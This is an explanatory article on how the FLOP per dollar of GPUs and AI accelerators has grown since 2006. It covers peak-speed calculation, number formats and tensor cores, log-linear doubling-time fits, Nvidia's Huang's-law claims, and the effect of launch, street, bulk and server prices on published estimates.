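# How fast FLOP per dollar has improved for GPUs and machine learning accelerators since 2006

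## What FLOP per dollar measures and how a doubling time is calculated

FLOP per dollar measures how much arithmetic a buyer of computer hardware gets for the money. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of numbers stored in a binary version of scientific notation, with a sign, some digits and an exponent. Training and running AI models takes enormous numbers of these operations, so their price strongly affects what AI developers can afford. Forecasters, economists and chip analysts have tracked that price for graphics chips from about 2006 onwards. Their estimates of how long FLOP per dollar takes to double range from under two years to more than four.

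### Why graphics chips, and why 2006

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip originally built to draw images on a screen. Drawing repeats the same small calculation for many pixels, so a modern GPU has thousands of simple cores working at once, while an ordinary processor has at most a few hundred more capable ones. This design also suits neural networks, whose work is mostly matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices in the standard way takes a billion multiplications and about as many additions, most of which can run in parallel. An AI accelerator is any chip that speeds up this work, including GPUs and chips with no graphics function, such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs).

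Early GPUs had separate circuits for each stage of drawing. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), this changed in 2006, when Nvidia, now the dominant GPU maker, released its Tesla design, which had one pool of identical cores that could handle a broader range of operations. In 2007, Nvidia released CUDA, its software for running general calculations on its GPUs, and the C870, the first chip in the paper's data-center series.

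Usable performance figures for GPUs begin around 2006. When the research group Epoch AI assembled a dataset of 470 GPUs, it checked fifteen models from before 2006 and found a speed in FLOP/s for only one, the Xbox 360's graphics chip. It found figures for Nvidia's GeForce 8800 GTX, from late 2006, and for the later models it sampled. Epoch AI excluded everything older, partly because nobody knew how the earlier figures had been derived.

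### Peak performance

Chip makers quote speed as peak performance, the number of operations a chip would complete each second if every arithmetic unit were busy on every tick of its clock. The unit is FLOP/s, which data sheets usually write as FLOPS, and a teraFLOPS (TFLOPS) is a trillion operations per second. The calculation is a single product:

peak performance = number of units × clock speed × operations per unit per clock cycle

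For example, Nvidia's A100 data-center GPU, released in 2020, has 6,912 general-purpose cores and a top clock speed of 1,410 MHz, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Unveils Its Next-Generation 7nm Ampere A100 GPU for Data Centers*. Each core can do one multiply-add (A × B + C) per cycle, which the industry counts as two operations. So the peak is 6,912 × 1.41 × 10⁹ × 2, or about 19.5 trillion operations per second (19.5 TFLOPS). Slides on the chip from ALCF (2021), the supercomputing center at Argonne National Laboratory, list the same figure.

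Real programs run slower than peak figures imply. Peak figures assume the boost clock, which a GPU can hold only for a limited time before it gets too hot, and cores often sit idle waiting for data from memory. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), common supercomputing workloads might reach 5% to 20% of peak, and AI training 20% to 70%. A constant shortfall would not affect the growth rate, but memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed, so peak figures quite possibly overstate the gain on some workloads.

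The 19.5 TFLOPS figure is for 32-bit numbers, a format called FP32. FP64 uses twice as many bits and is more precise, while FP16, FP8 and FP4 use fewer bits and are less precise. Units that multiply shorter numbers take up less of the chip and move less data, so designers can fit more of them, and AI models still work well with the lower precision.

Since 2017 Nvidia's data-center GPUs have also had tensor cores, units that do only matrix multiplication. A first-generation tensor core multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices of FP16 numbers and adds a third in one clock cycle. Each of the result's 16 entries needs four multiply-adds, so the core does 64 multiply-adds, or 128 floating-point operations, per cycle. The V100, the first chip with tensor cores, has 640 of them running at 1,530 MHz, and 640 × 128 × 1.53 × 10⁹ is about 125 TFLOPS. Its general-purpose cores reach 15.7 TFLOPS in FP32. The two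 figures can't be added together, so anyone calculating FLOP per dollar has to pick one.

One chip therefore has a whole column of peak speeds. These are the A100's, from Nvidia, with the product of speed and bit width alongside:

| Format and type of core | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | Speed × bits |
|---|---|---|
| FP32, general-purpose cores | 19.5 | 624 |
| FP16, general-purpose cores | 78 | 1,248 |
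| TF32, tensor cores | 156 | 4,992 |
| FP16, tensor cores | 312 | 4,992 |
| INT8 (8-bit integers), tensor cores | 624 | 4,992 |
| INT4 (4-bit integers), tensor cores | 1,248 | 4,992 |

TF32 is Nvidia's substitute for FP32 on tensor cores. It keeps only 19 bits of each number, but analysts generally classify it as a 32-bit format.

The right-hand column is constant for the tensor cores because halving the bits doubles the speed. This regularity makes Total Processing Performance, or TPP, a useful scale. The US Commerce Department uses TPP to decide which chips need an export license, and its October 2023 rule, available on GovInfo, defines TPP as 2 × MacTOPS × the bit length of the operation. MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-adds per second, in trillions. The 2 follows the same convention of counting a multiply-add as two operations, so TPP is the speed on the data sheet times the number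 of bits. If a chip's formats give different values, the highest one counts. The values are usually close, but the B300, Nvidia's top data-center GPU of 2025, runs FP4 about 3.1 times as fast as FP8, so its TPP is roughly 56,000 in FP4 and 36,000 in FP8.

Data sheets often list a second, higher figure for sparse performance. From the A100 on, tensor cores can skip multiplications by zero if at least two values in every group of four are zeros. Nvidia says this doubles the speed of standard tensor-core operations, which raises the A100's FP16 figure from 312 to 624 TFLOPS. Few workloads get this speedup automatically, because developers must first set half of the model's values to zero without degrading the model. Dense figures count every operation, and TPP under the export rule is always dense.

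### From speed to operations per dollar

FLOP/s per dollar is a chip's peak performance divided by its price. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2026) reports this measure as calculations per second per inflation-adjusted dollar of purchase price, excluding electricity and cooling. Inflation-adjusted, or real, dollars express every price in a single year's money, while nominal dollars are what buyers paid at the time.

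For example, the H100, which succeeded the A100 in 2022, reaches 989.4 TFLOPS in FP16 on its tensor cores, according to Glenn Lockwood's reference notes on the chip. Epoch AI, in its work on chip sales, uses a 2023 price of $30,000. Dividing performance by price gives 33 billion operations per second per dollar. In FP32 on its general-purpose cores, the chip reaches 66.9 TFLOPS, or 2.2 billion operations per second per dollar.

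FLOP per dollar is the total number of operations a dollar buys before the chip wears out or stops being worth running. It equals FLOP/s per dollar multiplied by the chip's service life in seconds. Epoch AI's 2023 study assumed a service life of two years, or about 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, following a 2020 report by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra. The H100's 3.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar then becomes about 2.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, if the chip runs at peak speed and is never idle. Dividing by the same number of seconds converts the best FP32 value in Epoch's study, 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar for an AMD gaming card, back to about 6.7 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar.

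Assuming a four-year chip life would double each of these totals but leave the growth rate unchanged, because the same constant multiplies old and new chips. Growth rates are therefore comparable between a study that uses FLOP/s per dollar and one that uses FLOP per dollar, but levels are comparable only if both assume the same chip life.

Some papers use the inverse ratio. AI Impacts, a project that studies the pace of AI progress, tracks the price of a unit of speed in *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), so progress appears as a falling line.

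### Fitting a growth rate

With a list of chips, their release dates and their FLOP/s per dollar, the usual next step is a log-linear fit. The assumption behind it is that the quantity Y grows by a constant percentage each year:

Y = α e^(βt), which is the same as ln Y = ln α + βt

Here t is the year, and α and β are numbers to estimate. Taking logarithms turns a curve into a straight line, since equal ratios become equal distances: 100, 200 and 400 have natural logarithms of 4.61, 5.30 and 5.99, each 0.69 above the last. Ordinary regression finds the line that passes closest to the points, and its slope is β. The annual growth rate is g = e^β − 1. Because a doubling always adds ln 2 (the 0.69 above) to the logarithm, and the line climbs by β each year, the time to double is

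doubling time = ln 2 / β = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

Replacing ln 2 with ln 10 gives the tenfold time, which is 3.32 times as long as the doubling time. A tenfold time of ten years is therefore a doubling time of about three years. Some studies instead report orders of magnitude (OOMs) per year, which is one divided by the tenfold time in years.

Here is the conversion for four published rates:

| Change per year | Doubling time (years) | Tenfold time (years) |
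|---|---|---|
| FLOP/s per dollar grows 30% | 2.6 | 8.8 |
| FLOP/s per dollar grows 41% | 2.0 | 6.7 |
| TPP per dollar grows 49% | 1.7 | 5.8 |
| Price per FLOP/s falls 24% | 2.5 | 8.4 |

The 30% is Epoch AI's estimate for leading data-center hardware, the 41% is Del Sozzo and colleagues' figure for FP16, and the 49% is Epoch AI's figure for the average dollar spent on AI chips since 2023. The last row is based on a 24% annual fall in the price of a given speed, a result by Martin Baily and co-authors that Del Sozzo and colleagues discuss. After a year, speed that cost a dollar costs 76 cents, so a dollar buys 1/0.76 = 1.32 times as much, which is 32% growth. Treating the 24% fall as 24% growth would give a doubling time of 3.2 years, which is too long.

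Chips scatter around the fitted line, so a careful study adds a confidence interval, a range that shows how uncertain the slope is. A common way to calculate it is the bootstrap. The analyst draws a new dataset at random from the old one, with some chips appearing more than once and others not at all, fits the line again, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. The middle 90% of the slopes is the 90% interval. Epoch AI's estimate of 49% a year had an interval of 36% to 66%, which corresponds to a doubling time between 1.4 and 2.3 years.

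Del Sozzo and colleagues instead calculate the uncertainty from a formula, in which the standard error of the doubling time is ln 2/β² times the standard error of β. The same standard error in β therefore makes the doubling time less certain when growth is slower. A standard error of 0.03 in β gives a standard error of 0.3 years in the doubling time at 30% annual growth, but only 0.13 years at 49%.

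If the intervals of two trends do not overlap, the trends almost certainly differ, but overlap does not show that they are the same. An interval covers only the scatter within one dataset, so two studies can report narrow intervals that do not overlap and both be right about the chips and prices they chose.

### Combining performance and price

Performance per dollar grows more slowly than performance whenever chips get dearer. The two rates combine by division:

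g(per dollar) = (1 + g(performance)) / (1 + g(price)) − 1

Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the FP16 speed of Nvidia's data-center GPUs grew 62.3% a year while launch prices grew 14.8%. Dividing the two growth factors gives the annual growth in speed per dollar, 1.623/1.148 − 1, or 41.4%. Subtracting the percentages gives 47.5%, which is too high. Their direct fit to FP16 speed per dollar gave 40.8%. The small gap from 41.4% is unsurprising, because the direct fit left out roughly a third of the GPUs, for which they could find no reliable launch price.

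Adjusting for inflation works the same way. If the general price level rises 3% a year, a 45% annual increase in FLOP per nominal dollar is a 49% increase per real dollar (1.45 × 1.03 − 1).

### Four choices behind every estimate

Analysts agree on this arithmetic but choose different inputs, beginning with the number format. Our World in Data uses FP32 throughout, Del Sozzo and colleagues fit a separate line for each of three formats, and Epoch AI's work on chip sales uses TPP.

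The price can be the maker's launch price, what resellers charged later, or an estimate of what large buyers paid, with or without the surrounding equipment. For its 30% estimate, Epoch AI divided the price of a whole eight-GPU server by eight.

Researchers also choose which chips to include. Epoch AI's 470 GPUs came from AMD, Intel and Nvidia and included many gaming cards, whereas Del Sozzo and colleagues collected 102 GPUs, all of them Nvidia data-center models.

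Finally, the result depends on how chips are weighted. An ordinary regression counts every model once, whether Nvidia sold a few thousand of it or a few million. Epoch AI's chip-sales measure instead divides the total TPP of all the chips sold in a quarter by the total money spent on them. Suppose one chip offers 1 unit of performance per dollar and another offers 2, and buyers spend 90% of their money on the first. Counting each model once gives an average of 1.5, while weighting by dollars spent gives 1.1.

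## How the number format changes the measured rate

Nvidia's H100 has a different peak speed in each number format, so at a single price it has several values of FLOP/s per dollar. At the 2023 price of $30,000 they are:

| Format and type of core | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | Multiple of FP32 | Billion operations per second per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64, general-purpose cores | 33.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
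| FP32, general-purpose cores | 66.9 | 1 | 2.2 |
| TF32, tensor cores | 494.7 | 7.4 | 16.5 |
| FP16, tensor cores | 989.4 | 14.8 | 33.0 |
| FP8 or INT8, tensor cores | 1,978.9 | 29.6 | 66.0 |
| FP8 or INT8, tensor cores, sparse | 3,957.8 | 59.2 | 131.9 |

The highest value is 118 times the lowest. A study that uses one format throughout measures how fast that kind of arithmetic gets cheaper. If a study switches to shorter formats as they appear, its growth rate also includes the gap between formats and is therefore higher.

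### Why fewer bits give more operations

A processor multiplies two binary numbers by long multiplication, combining every bit of one with every bit of the other and adding up the results. Halving the length of both numbers therefore cuts the work to about a quarter. In *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), a lecture in Singapore, Nvidia's chief scientist William Dally gave this as the reason a 16-bit operation takes a quarter of the energy of a 32-bit one.

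The circuits shrink by a similar factor. To multiply two numbers, a floating-point unit multiplies their significant digits and adds their exponents, and the addition takes little circuitry. FP32 has 24 significant bits and FP16 has 11, so the multiplier handles 576 pairs of bits in FP32 and 121 in FP16, a ratio of 4.8. Epoch AI cites a measured ratio of about five between the areas of FP64 and FP32 multipliers, and a similar one between FP32 and FP16.

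Halving the length of the numbers usually only doubles peak speed, because a chip must also deliver the numbers to the multipliers, and the wiring this requires is proportional to their length. Wiring that carries 1,024 bits per clock cycle can supply 32 numbers in FP32 or 64 in FP16. Four times as many FP16 multipliers would sit idle half the time unless the designers widened the wiring too.

Doubling speed when the number of bits is halved is a design convention, and some chips depart from it. The A100's general-purpose cores run FP16 four times as fast as FP32. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that going from 32 to 64 bits generally makes tensor cores and general-purpose cores at least 16 times slower, because AI rarely needs FP64 and Nvidia gives it little chip area. According to SemiAnalysis, the B300 has unusually high FP4 speed because Nvidia replaced many FP64 units with FP4 and FP6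 ones.

### What tensor cores added in 2017

Tensor cores also save energy by reducing overhead, which has little to do with the length of the numbers. Before a general-purpose core can do any arithmetic, it has to fetch and decode an instruction and fetch the numbers. Dally estimated that these steps used about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), against 1.5 for the multiply-add itself, so overhead took about 95% of the energy.

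Nvidia's engineers reduced the energy overhead by making each instruction do more arithmetic. An instruction they added around 2015 did four multiply-adds, which cut the overhead from 20 times the energy of the arithmetic to five times. In 2017, the V100's tensor cores did 64 multiply-adds per instruction. The arithmetic for each instruction used 110 picojoules and the overhead was still 30, so a multiply-add used about 2.2 picojoules in total, one-fourteenth of the 31.5 it used on a general-purpose core. Because a chip's power is limited, energy saved on instructions can go into more arithmetic.

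Comparing FP32 on general-purpose cores with FP16 on tensor cores mixes the gain from specialized hardware with the gain from shorter numbers. On the A100, moving from FP32 on general-purpose cores to TF32 on tensor cores raises throughput by a factor of 8, and moving from TF32 to FP16 doubles it again. Even the factor of 8 comes partly from shorter numbers, because TF32 drops 13 mantissa bits before multiplying.

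### Epoch AI's 2023 study

The best-known study of these gains across many chips is Epoch AI's 2023 paper by Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos. It covers 47 accelerators, released between 2010 and 2023, that researchers had used in notable machine learning experiments. Most were Nvidia GPUs and Google TPUs. The researchers used launch prices, adjusted for inflation. Google only rents out its TPUs, so they estimated TPU prices from the Google Cloud rental price on July 3, 2023, assuming that 40% of it was profit.

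For the 33 chips with enough data to calculate FP32 operations per dollar, the fitted doubling time was 2.1 years, with a 90% interval of 1.6 to 2.9 years. This is equivalent to growth of 39% a year, with a range of 27% to 54%. FP32 speed alone doubled every 2.3 years. Taken literally, the two results mean that real prices fell slightly while chips got faster, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference probably isn't meaningful.

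The 2.1 years applies to FP32 only. The study had between seven and ten chips for each of the main tensor-core formats, too few to fit a growth rate, so it reported how much faster each format was. The researchers divided a chip's speed in each format by the same chip's FP32 speed, after removing chips with no dedicated support for the format, and averaged the ratios:

| Format | 2023 study | Updated estimate |
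|---|---|---|
| TF32 | about 5x | 6x |
| FP16, tensor cores | about 8x | 11x |
| INT8 | about 13x | 13x |
| INT4 | about 18x | not given |

They called these estimates "very speculative", and their summary rounds the FP16 gain up to 10x. They also wrote that the gains were worth 3 to 9 years of ordinary progress. The 3-year figure looks too low. At a doubling time of 2.3 years, a 5x gain is worth 5.3 years and an 18x gain is worth 9.6.

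Epoch AI's updated estimates use a larger dataset, which runs to late 2025, and a different method. Epoch AI fits one trend line per format and measures the average gap between that line and the FP32 line over the years that both cover. The rise from 8x to 11x may therefore come partly from the change in method. The lines also cover different chips, since the FP16 line includes recent TPUs for which the dataset has no FP32 speed. On the new estimates, tensor cores and shorter formats account for about half of the total performance improvement since their introduction.

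The update also gives the H100's INT8 gain over FP32 as 59x, where the 2023 study had 30x. The 59x compares a sparse INT8 speed with a dense FP32 speed, so 30x is the figure to use. NVIDIA's product page for the H100 lists 3,958 trillion operations per second in INT8 with sparsity and 67 trillion in FP32, a ratio of 59. The dense INT8 speed is 1,979 trillion. Epoch AI's own table lists the dense speed, 2.0 × 10¹⁵, and 6.7 × 10¹³ for FP32, a ratio of 30.

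### When the ranking of two chips flips

Which chip delivers the most operations per dollar can also depend on the format. In FP32, the leader in Epoch AI's 2023 study was AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a gaming card from late 2022. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, released two months earlier, is faster in FP32, at 83 TFLOPS against 61, but its higher price leaves it with fewer operations per dollar. In INT4, the RTX 4090 delivers about 10 times as many operations per dollar as the Radeon, according to the study.

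In Epoch AI's data, the RTX 4090's tensor cores reach about 330 TFLOPS in FP16, four times the card's FP32 speed, and 660 trillion operations per second in INT8, eight times its FP32 speed. An FP32 comparison leaves out the tensor cores, although the buyer pays for them.

Developers use INT4 mostly for inference (running a trained model), although Epoch AI described it as common in training. The factor of 10 therefore matters much more to someone running a compressed model at home than to someone training one.

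### A one-time jump inside a growth rate

Suppose FLOP/s per dollar doubles every 2.5 years in a fixed format, and that at some point tensor cores and FP16 arrive together and make everything 8 times faster. Since 8 is 2 × 2 × 2, the jump adds three doublings. An analyst who compares the first chip with the last, each in its best format, will find:

measured doubling time = W / (W/D + log₂ m)

where W is the length of the period in years, D is the underlying doubling time and m is the size of the jump.

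| Period | Doublings from the trend | Doublings from the jump | Measured doubling time | With a fitted line, jump halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 4 | 3 | 1.4 years | 1.2 years |
| 20 years | 8 | 3 | 1.8 years | 1.6 years |

The underlying trend is the same in each row. The shorter period makes growth look faster because it spreads the same jump over fewer years. Projecting the first row's 1.4-year doubling time ten years ahead would give a 128-fold gain, while the underlying trend gives 16-fold.

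The last column uses a log-linear fit. If the chips are evenly spaced in time and the jump comes halfway, the jump counts one and a half times in the fitted slope, so the trend looks faster still. A jump near the end of the period counts for less. If it comes nine years into a ten-year period, the fitted doubling time is 1.8 years.

Unlike in this example, the gain on real chips came in stages. On Nvidia's main data-center GPUs, FP16 on tensor cores was 8 times as fast as FP32 in 2017 (V100), 16 times in 2020 (A100) and 15 times in 2022 (H100). For Blackwell (2024), Nvidia's specifications work out to 2,500 TFLOPS per GPU in dense FP16 and 80 in FP32, a ratio of 31. Epoch AI's updated averages assume that the trend lines for the formats are close to parallel, and Epoch AI warns that the estimates would be less accurate if leading chips followed a different path. On these four chips, the lines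 have been moving apart.

FP32 speed has grown more slowly than FP16 speed on tensor cores. From the V100 to Blackwell, FP32 speed rose about fivefold in seven years, doubling every 3 years, while FP16 speed on tensor cores rose 20-fold, doubling every 1.6 years. When Epoch AI introduced its hardware database, it likewise estimated that raw operations per second grew around 20% a year, before counting the gains from tensor cores and shorter formats. FP32 therefore understates what AI developers have gained since 2017, and a series that starts before 2017 and later switches to tensor cores contains a jump. Del Sozzo and colleagues used series that make this switch to estimate that FLOP per dollar for Nvidia's data-center GPUs grew 41% a year in FP16 and 31% in FP32.

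A 4-bit format can be halved only twice, to 2 bits and then to 1, and Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that the narrowing can continue. The saving on instructions is also nearly used up. Dally put the instruction overhead on current GPUs at about 11%, so removing all of it would make the arithmetic only about 1.12 times as efficient. Dally is looking at other ways to improve efficiency, such as storing numbers as logarithms, which makes multiplication easier but addition harder.

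### Huang's law

Nvidia quotes growth rates much higher than any of these. According to Merritt's post on Nvidia's blog, *Heeding Huang's Law*, the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* was the first to call this kind of growth Huang's law, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on* recounts how the journalist Christopher Mims popularized the name in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2020, using it for the observation that AI chips "more than double in performance every two years". The claims have since grown, and at Nvidia's conference in March 2024 Huang said that the company had increased computing 1,000 times in eight years (AIwire, 2024), which is a doubling every 0.8 years.

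This claim is based on a slide in Wright's (2024) presentation, *NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture, Powering the AI Factory*. The slide gives one speed for each generation, in whichever format was newest at the time. The right-hand column below gives every generation's speed in dense FP16.

| Generation | Speed on Nvidia's slide (TFLOPS) | Format on the slide | Dense FP16 (TFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
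| Pascal (P100, 2016) | 19 | FP16 | 19 |
| Volta (V100, 2017) | 130 | FP16 | 130 |
| Ampere (A100, 2020) | 620 | FP16, sparse | 312 |
| Hopper (H100, 2022) | 4,000 | FP8, sparse | 989 |
| Blackwell (B200, 2024) | 20,000 | FP4, sparse | 2,500 |
| Total growth | 1,053x | | 132x |

The Next Platform's *Nvidia Unfolds GPU, Interconnect Roadmaps Out To 2027* (2024) calculates the 1,053x gain and attributes a factor of 4 to cutting the numbers from 16 bits to 4. Without that factor, the gain is 263x, which still includes sparsity. Sun, who maintains a comparison of Nvidia's chips, lists the B200's FP4 speed as 10,000 TFLOPS dense and 20,000 sparse, so skipping zeros accounts for another factor of 2. Removing that leaves about 130x, which comes partly from tensor cores, better manufacturing and a doubling of the silicon, since each Blackwell GPU is two large chips joined together.

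Nvidia's own engineers also credit the number format with a large share. Merritt reports how Dally broke down a 1,000-fold gain over ten years in a 2023 talk:

- 16x from simpler number formats
- 12.5x from instructions that do more work
- 2.5x from better manufacturing
- 2x from sparsity

In 2026 Dally extended the comparison to 5,000x over twelve years, from a 2012 chip running FP32 to Blackwell running FP4. The number format contributed 32x, manufacturing 3x, sparsity 2x and the doubled silicon 2x, which leaves about 13x for the instructions. Going from 32 bits to 4 halves the width three times, which would be worth 8x if each halving doubled the speed. Dally credits the format with more because halving the width of a multiplication cuts its energy by more than half. By that accounting, going from 16 bits to 4 is worth 8x, which reduces the 130x above to about 65x.

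These figures don't account for price. A P100 cost around $5,000 at launch, according to The Next Platform, and a Blackwell GPU was expected to cost $35,000 to $40,000, about 7.5 times as much. Dividing the 132x gain by 7.5 gives about 17.5x per dollar in eight years, or 43% a year, which doubles every 1.9 years. That is close to the 41% a year that Del Sozzo and colleagues found by fitting a trend to many more chips.

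Huang compared Nvidia's record with Moore's law, which he put at 10x every five years, or 40x over eight years. Blackwell's gain in speed per chip at equal precision is well above that, but its gain per dollar is well below it.

### Which formats buyers use in 2026

Buyers benefit from shorter number formats only if their models tolerate the lower precision. Training is harder than inference because it adds up many tiny corrections, which short numbers can round away. BF16, a 16-bit format from Google, has been the usual choice for training for several years. It covers about the same range as FP32 with fewer digits. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models in BF16, according to Glenn Lockwood's notes, *low precision training*. FP8 is now common too. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model partly in FP8, and the translation company DeepL uses FP8 for both training and inference on its 544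 H100s.

FP8 has twice the peak speed of BF16, but training runs have sped up much less. Nvidia estimated DeepSeek's speedup at 38%. The PyTorch project, which develops a widely used AI programming library, measured speedups of 22% to 28% on up to 1,856 GPUs, with the model learning just as well as in BF16. Doubling the peak speed therefore gave only about 0.3 to 0.5 of a doubling in training speed.

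Lockwood's notes explain why FP8 training falls short of its theoretical speedup. Engineers have to divide the model into parts that can safely run in FP8, parts that need 16 bits and parts that need more. An FP8 number covers a narrow range, so they also multiply each block of numbers by a scaling factor to keep it within that range. Smaller blocks make training safer but add more work. The H100 has to apply fine-grained scaling in software. Blackwell does it in hardware, for blocks of 32 numbers, and Nvidia's tests suggest a gain of 50% to 60% over BF16.

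Training in 4 bits is at an earlier stage. In 2025 Nvidia trained a model with 12 billion parameters in its own 4-bit format, NVFP4, and reported the same quality as in FP8, but did not disclose how much time this saved over the whole run. Rubin, Nvidia's generation after Blackwell, is meant for more 4-bit training. Sun lists Rubin's FP4 speed as 35,000 TFLOPS for training and 50,000 for inference.

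Inference tolerates short number formats better than training does, and its speedup can exceed what peak speeds imply. Sarı, in *LLM Quantization* (March 2026), ran Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on a single H100 at several precisions. The INT4 version was 2.7 times as fast as the BF16 version. The H100 has no FP4 mode, so the speedup most likely came from reading fewer bits from memory, which often limits inference more than arithmetic does. The INT4 version lost less than 2 points on MMLU-Pro, a broad reasoning test, but 8 points on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. A chatbot operator might accept that loss, but a company selling a coding assistant might stay with FP8 or BF16 and get fewer operations per dollar.

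## Which price goes into the ratio

A GPU's peak speed is public, but the price of a data-center GPU is usually private. Nvidia negotiates with its largest customers and sells much of the rest through server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, so analysts estimate prices from news reports, retailers' listings and company accounts. The dataset behind *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) has 142 prices for 24 chips between 2015 and 2023, of which only 52 are purchase prices and the other 90 are cloud rental rates. Estimates of the H100's price range from about $20,000 to $40,000, so estimates of its FLOP/s per dollar can differ by a factor of two.

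### Launch price

The launch price is what the maker asks for a new product. Nvidia and AMD announce one for each gaming card, but most data-center GPUs don't have one. In 2020 Nvidia launched the DGX A100, a server with eight A100 GPUs, at $199,000, or about $25,000 per GPU. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-sales data, that may be the last list price Nvidia gave a flagship AI product. Epoch AI takes the release prices in its database of machine learning hardware from news coverage and archives of hardware prices.

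Launch prices suit long trends because every chip gets one price, from when it was new, but they can still mislead. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives release prices of $5,700 for the P100 in 2016 and $34,000 for the H100 in 2022, and credits the H100 with 17 times as much computation per dollar. In dense FP16, the H100 is 52 times as fast and 6 times as expensive, a gain of 8.7x. The 17x figure probably comes from comparing the H100's FP8 speed with the P100's FP16 speed, which doubles the gain. The $34,000 also matches one eighth of the price of an H100 server in 2023. If it comes from there, the comparison understates the gain, because it uses the price of a bare card for the P100 and a share of a server's price for the H100.

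### Street price

The street price is what buyers pay resellers after launch. Figures for it come from shop listings and press reports, so they are often asking prices, and shortages can push them up. Epoch AI found reports of H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, priced from $35,000 to $69,000, and judged the top of that range almost certainly unrepresentative.

Street prices of older chips also fall when a better chip comes out, because few people would buy the old one at its old price. CNBC reported that a standalone A100 cost around $10,000 in 2023, compared with $25,000 per GPU in the 2020 server. Part of that gap is the cost of the rest of the server, but the chip itself had probably got cheaper too. At $10,000, an A100 delivers 31 billion FP16 operations per second per dollar, and an H100 at $30,000 delivers 33 billion. Comparing the two chips at 2023 prices would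 therefore show almost no progress between generations, even though a buyer in 2020 got far fewer operations per second per dollar from an A100. AI Impacts tracked release prices and later market prices separately.

### Negotiated bulk price

Cloud companies, AI labs and national laboratories buy thousands of GPUs at a time and pay less than the street price. Most of the money goes through these deals, so the bulk price best measures what AI developers get for a dollar, but it is also the hardest price to find. In September 2024 the *Financial Times* quoted SemiAnalysis's estimate that Nvidia was selling H100s for $20,000 to $23,000 after a recent price cut.

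*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of large computing clusters by taking 15% off calculated prices, the discount that best reconciled its estimates with reported costs. Discounts vary widely between buyers. Analysts at Citi implied that Microsoft paid a third less than other buyers, and The Next Platform's reporting implies that Oak Ridge National Laboratory got close to half off the GPUs in its Summit supercomputer.

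A discount changes the growth rate only if the percentage off changes over time. Suppose a buyer gets half off in 2018 and pays full price in 2023, while FLOP/s per dollar at list prices grows 30% a year. The buyer's FLOP/s per dollar then grows only 13% a year.

The best direct evidence on bulk prices comes from Jensen Huang, who said in late 2025 that Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs outside China for $100 billion. Hopper covers the H100 and the H200, which has more memory. The average is $25,000 per GPU, although both numbers look rounded. Epoch AI's estimate, from Nvidia's reported revenue, was about $126 billion, or around $30,000 per GPU, but some of that revenue may come from server parts, software or other chips.

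Epoch AI also uses Nvidia's shipment figures to check its prices. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) reports that its analysts found a bug in January 2026 that had made their H100 and H200 prices too high. Fixing it lowered the prices, which implied that Nvidia had sold more chips than it had disclosed, so the analysts raised their price assumptions slightly. The resulting prices are therefore partly fitted to Nvidia's disclosed shipments and can't independently confirm them.

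### Price of the bare module

A module is the GPU with its memory on a small board, without the server around it. Server makers and cloud companies that build their own servers pay the module price. For the H100, Epoch AI uses $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. Each figure is close to the middle of a range, such as $27,000 to $35,000 for 2023 and $22,000 to $30,000 for 2025.

Other estimates are lower. In May 2023 SemiAnalysis put the eight GPUs in an H100 server at $195,000, or about $24,000 each. Epoch AI found no other report of H100s at that price during the mid-2023 shortage, and was unsure whether buyers could get it without buying the whole bundle. Epoch AI set its 2024 and 2025 prices above the lowest reports, partly to allow for the server parts in Nvidia's revenue, so its module price probably includes a small part of the server's price.

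### One eighth of a server

Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar grows about 30% a year (Rahman 2024, *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*, published in October 2024). Because a GPU can't run without a server, Epoch AI sets the price of each GPU at one eighth of the price of an eight-GPU DGX server, which includes the processors and the links between GPUs. It uses the server's price when the GPU came out and adjusts it to October 2022, when the H100 was released, using a producer price index for the data industry.

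In November 2026, Epoch AI's overview of AI chips still said that FLOP per dollar had doubled roughly every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or grown 32% a year, and that Blackwell continued the pattern. The headline rate on its dashboard, *Trends in AI* (2026), is now 49% a year for the average dollar spent since 2023.

The server method can cover only a handful of chips, so each price has a large effect on the result. Nvidia's main eight-GPU DGX servers through 2023 used the P100, V100, A100 and H100. Dividing a GPU's FP16 speed by one eighth of the server's price gives 12.5 billion operations per second per dollar for the A100 in 2020 and 29.3 billion for the H100, using SemiAnalysis's 2023 estimate of about $270,000 for the H100 server. The annual rate for this 2.3x gain depends on the dates used. It is 34% from the A100's first shipments in June 2020 to the H100 price estimate in May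 2023, but 44% if the period ends with the H100's first shipments in October 2022.

Server prices have also changed relative to the prices of the GPUs inside them. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that a DGX server cost 1.54 times as much as its GPUs for the P100, 1.69 times for the V100 and 1.66 times for the A100. SemiAnalysis's figures for the H100 give a ratio of 1.38. If these ratios are right, server prices rose proportionally less than GPU prices from the A100 to the H100, and a series based on servers shows about 20% more progress over that generation than one based on GPU modules.

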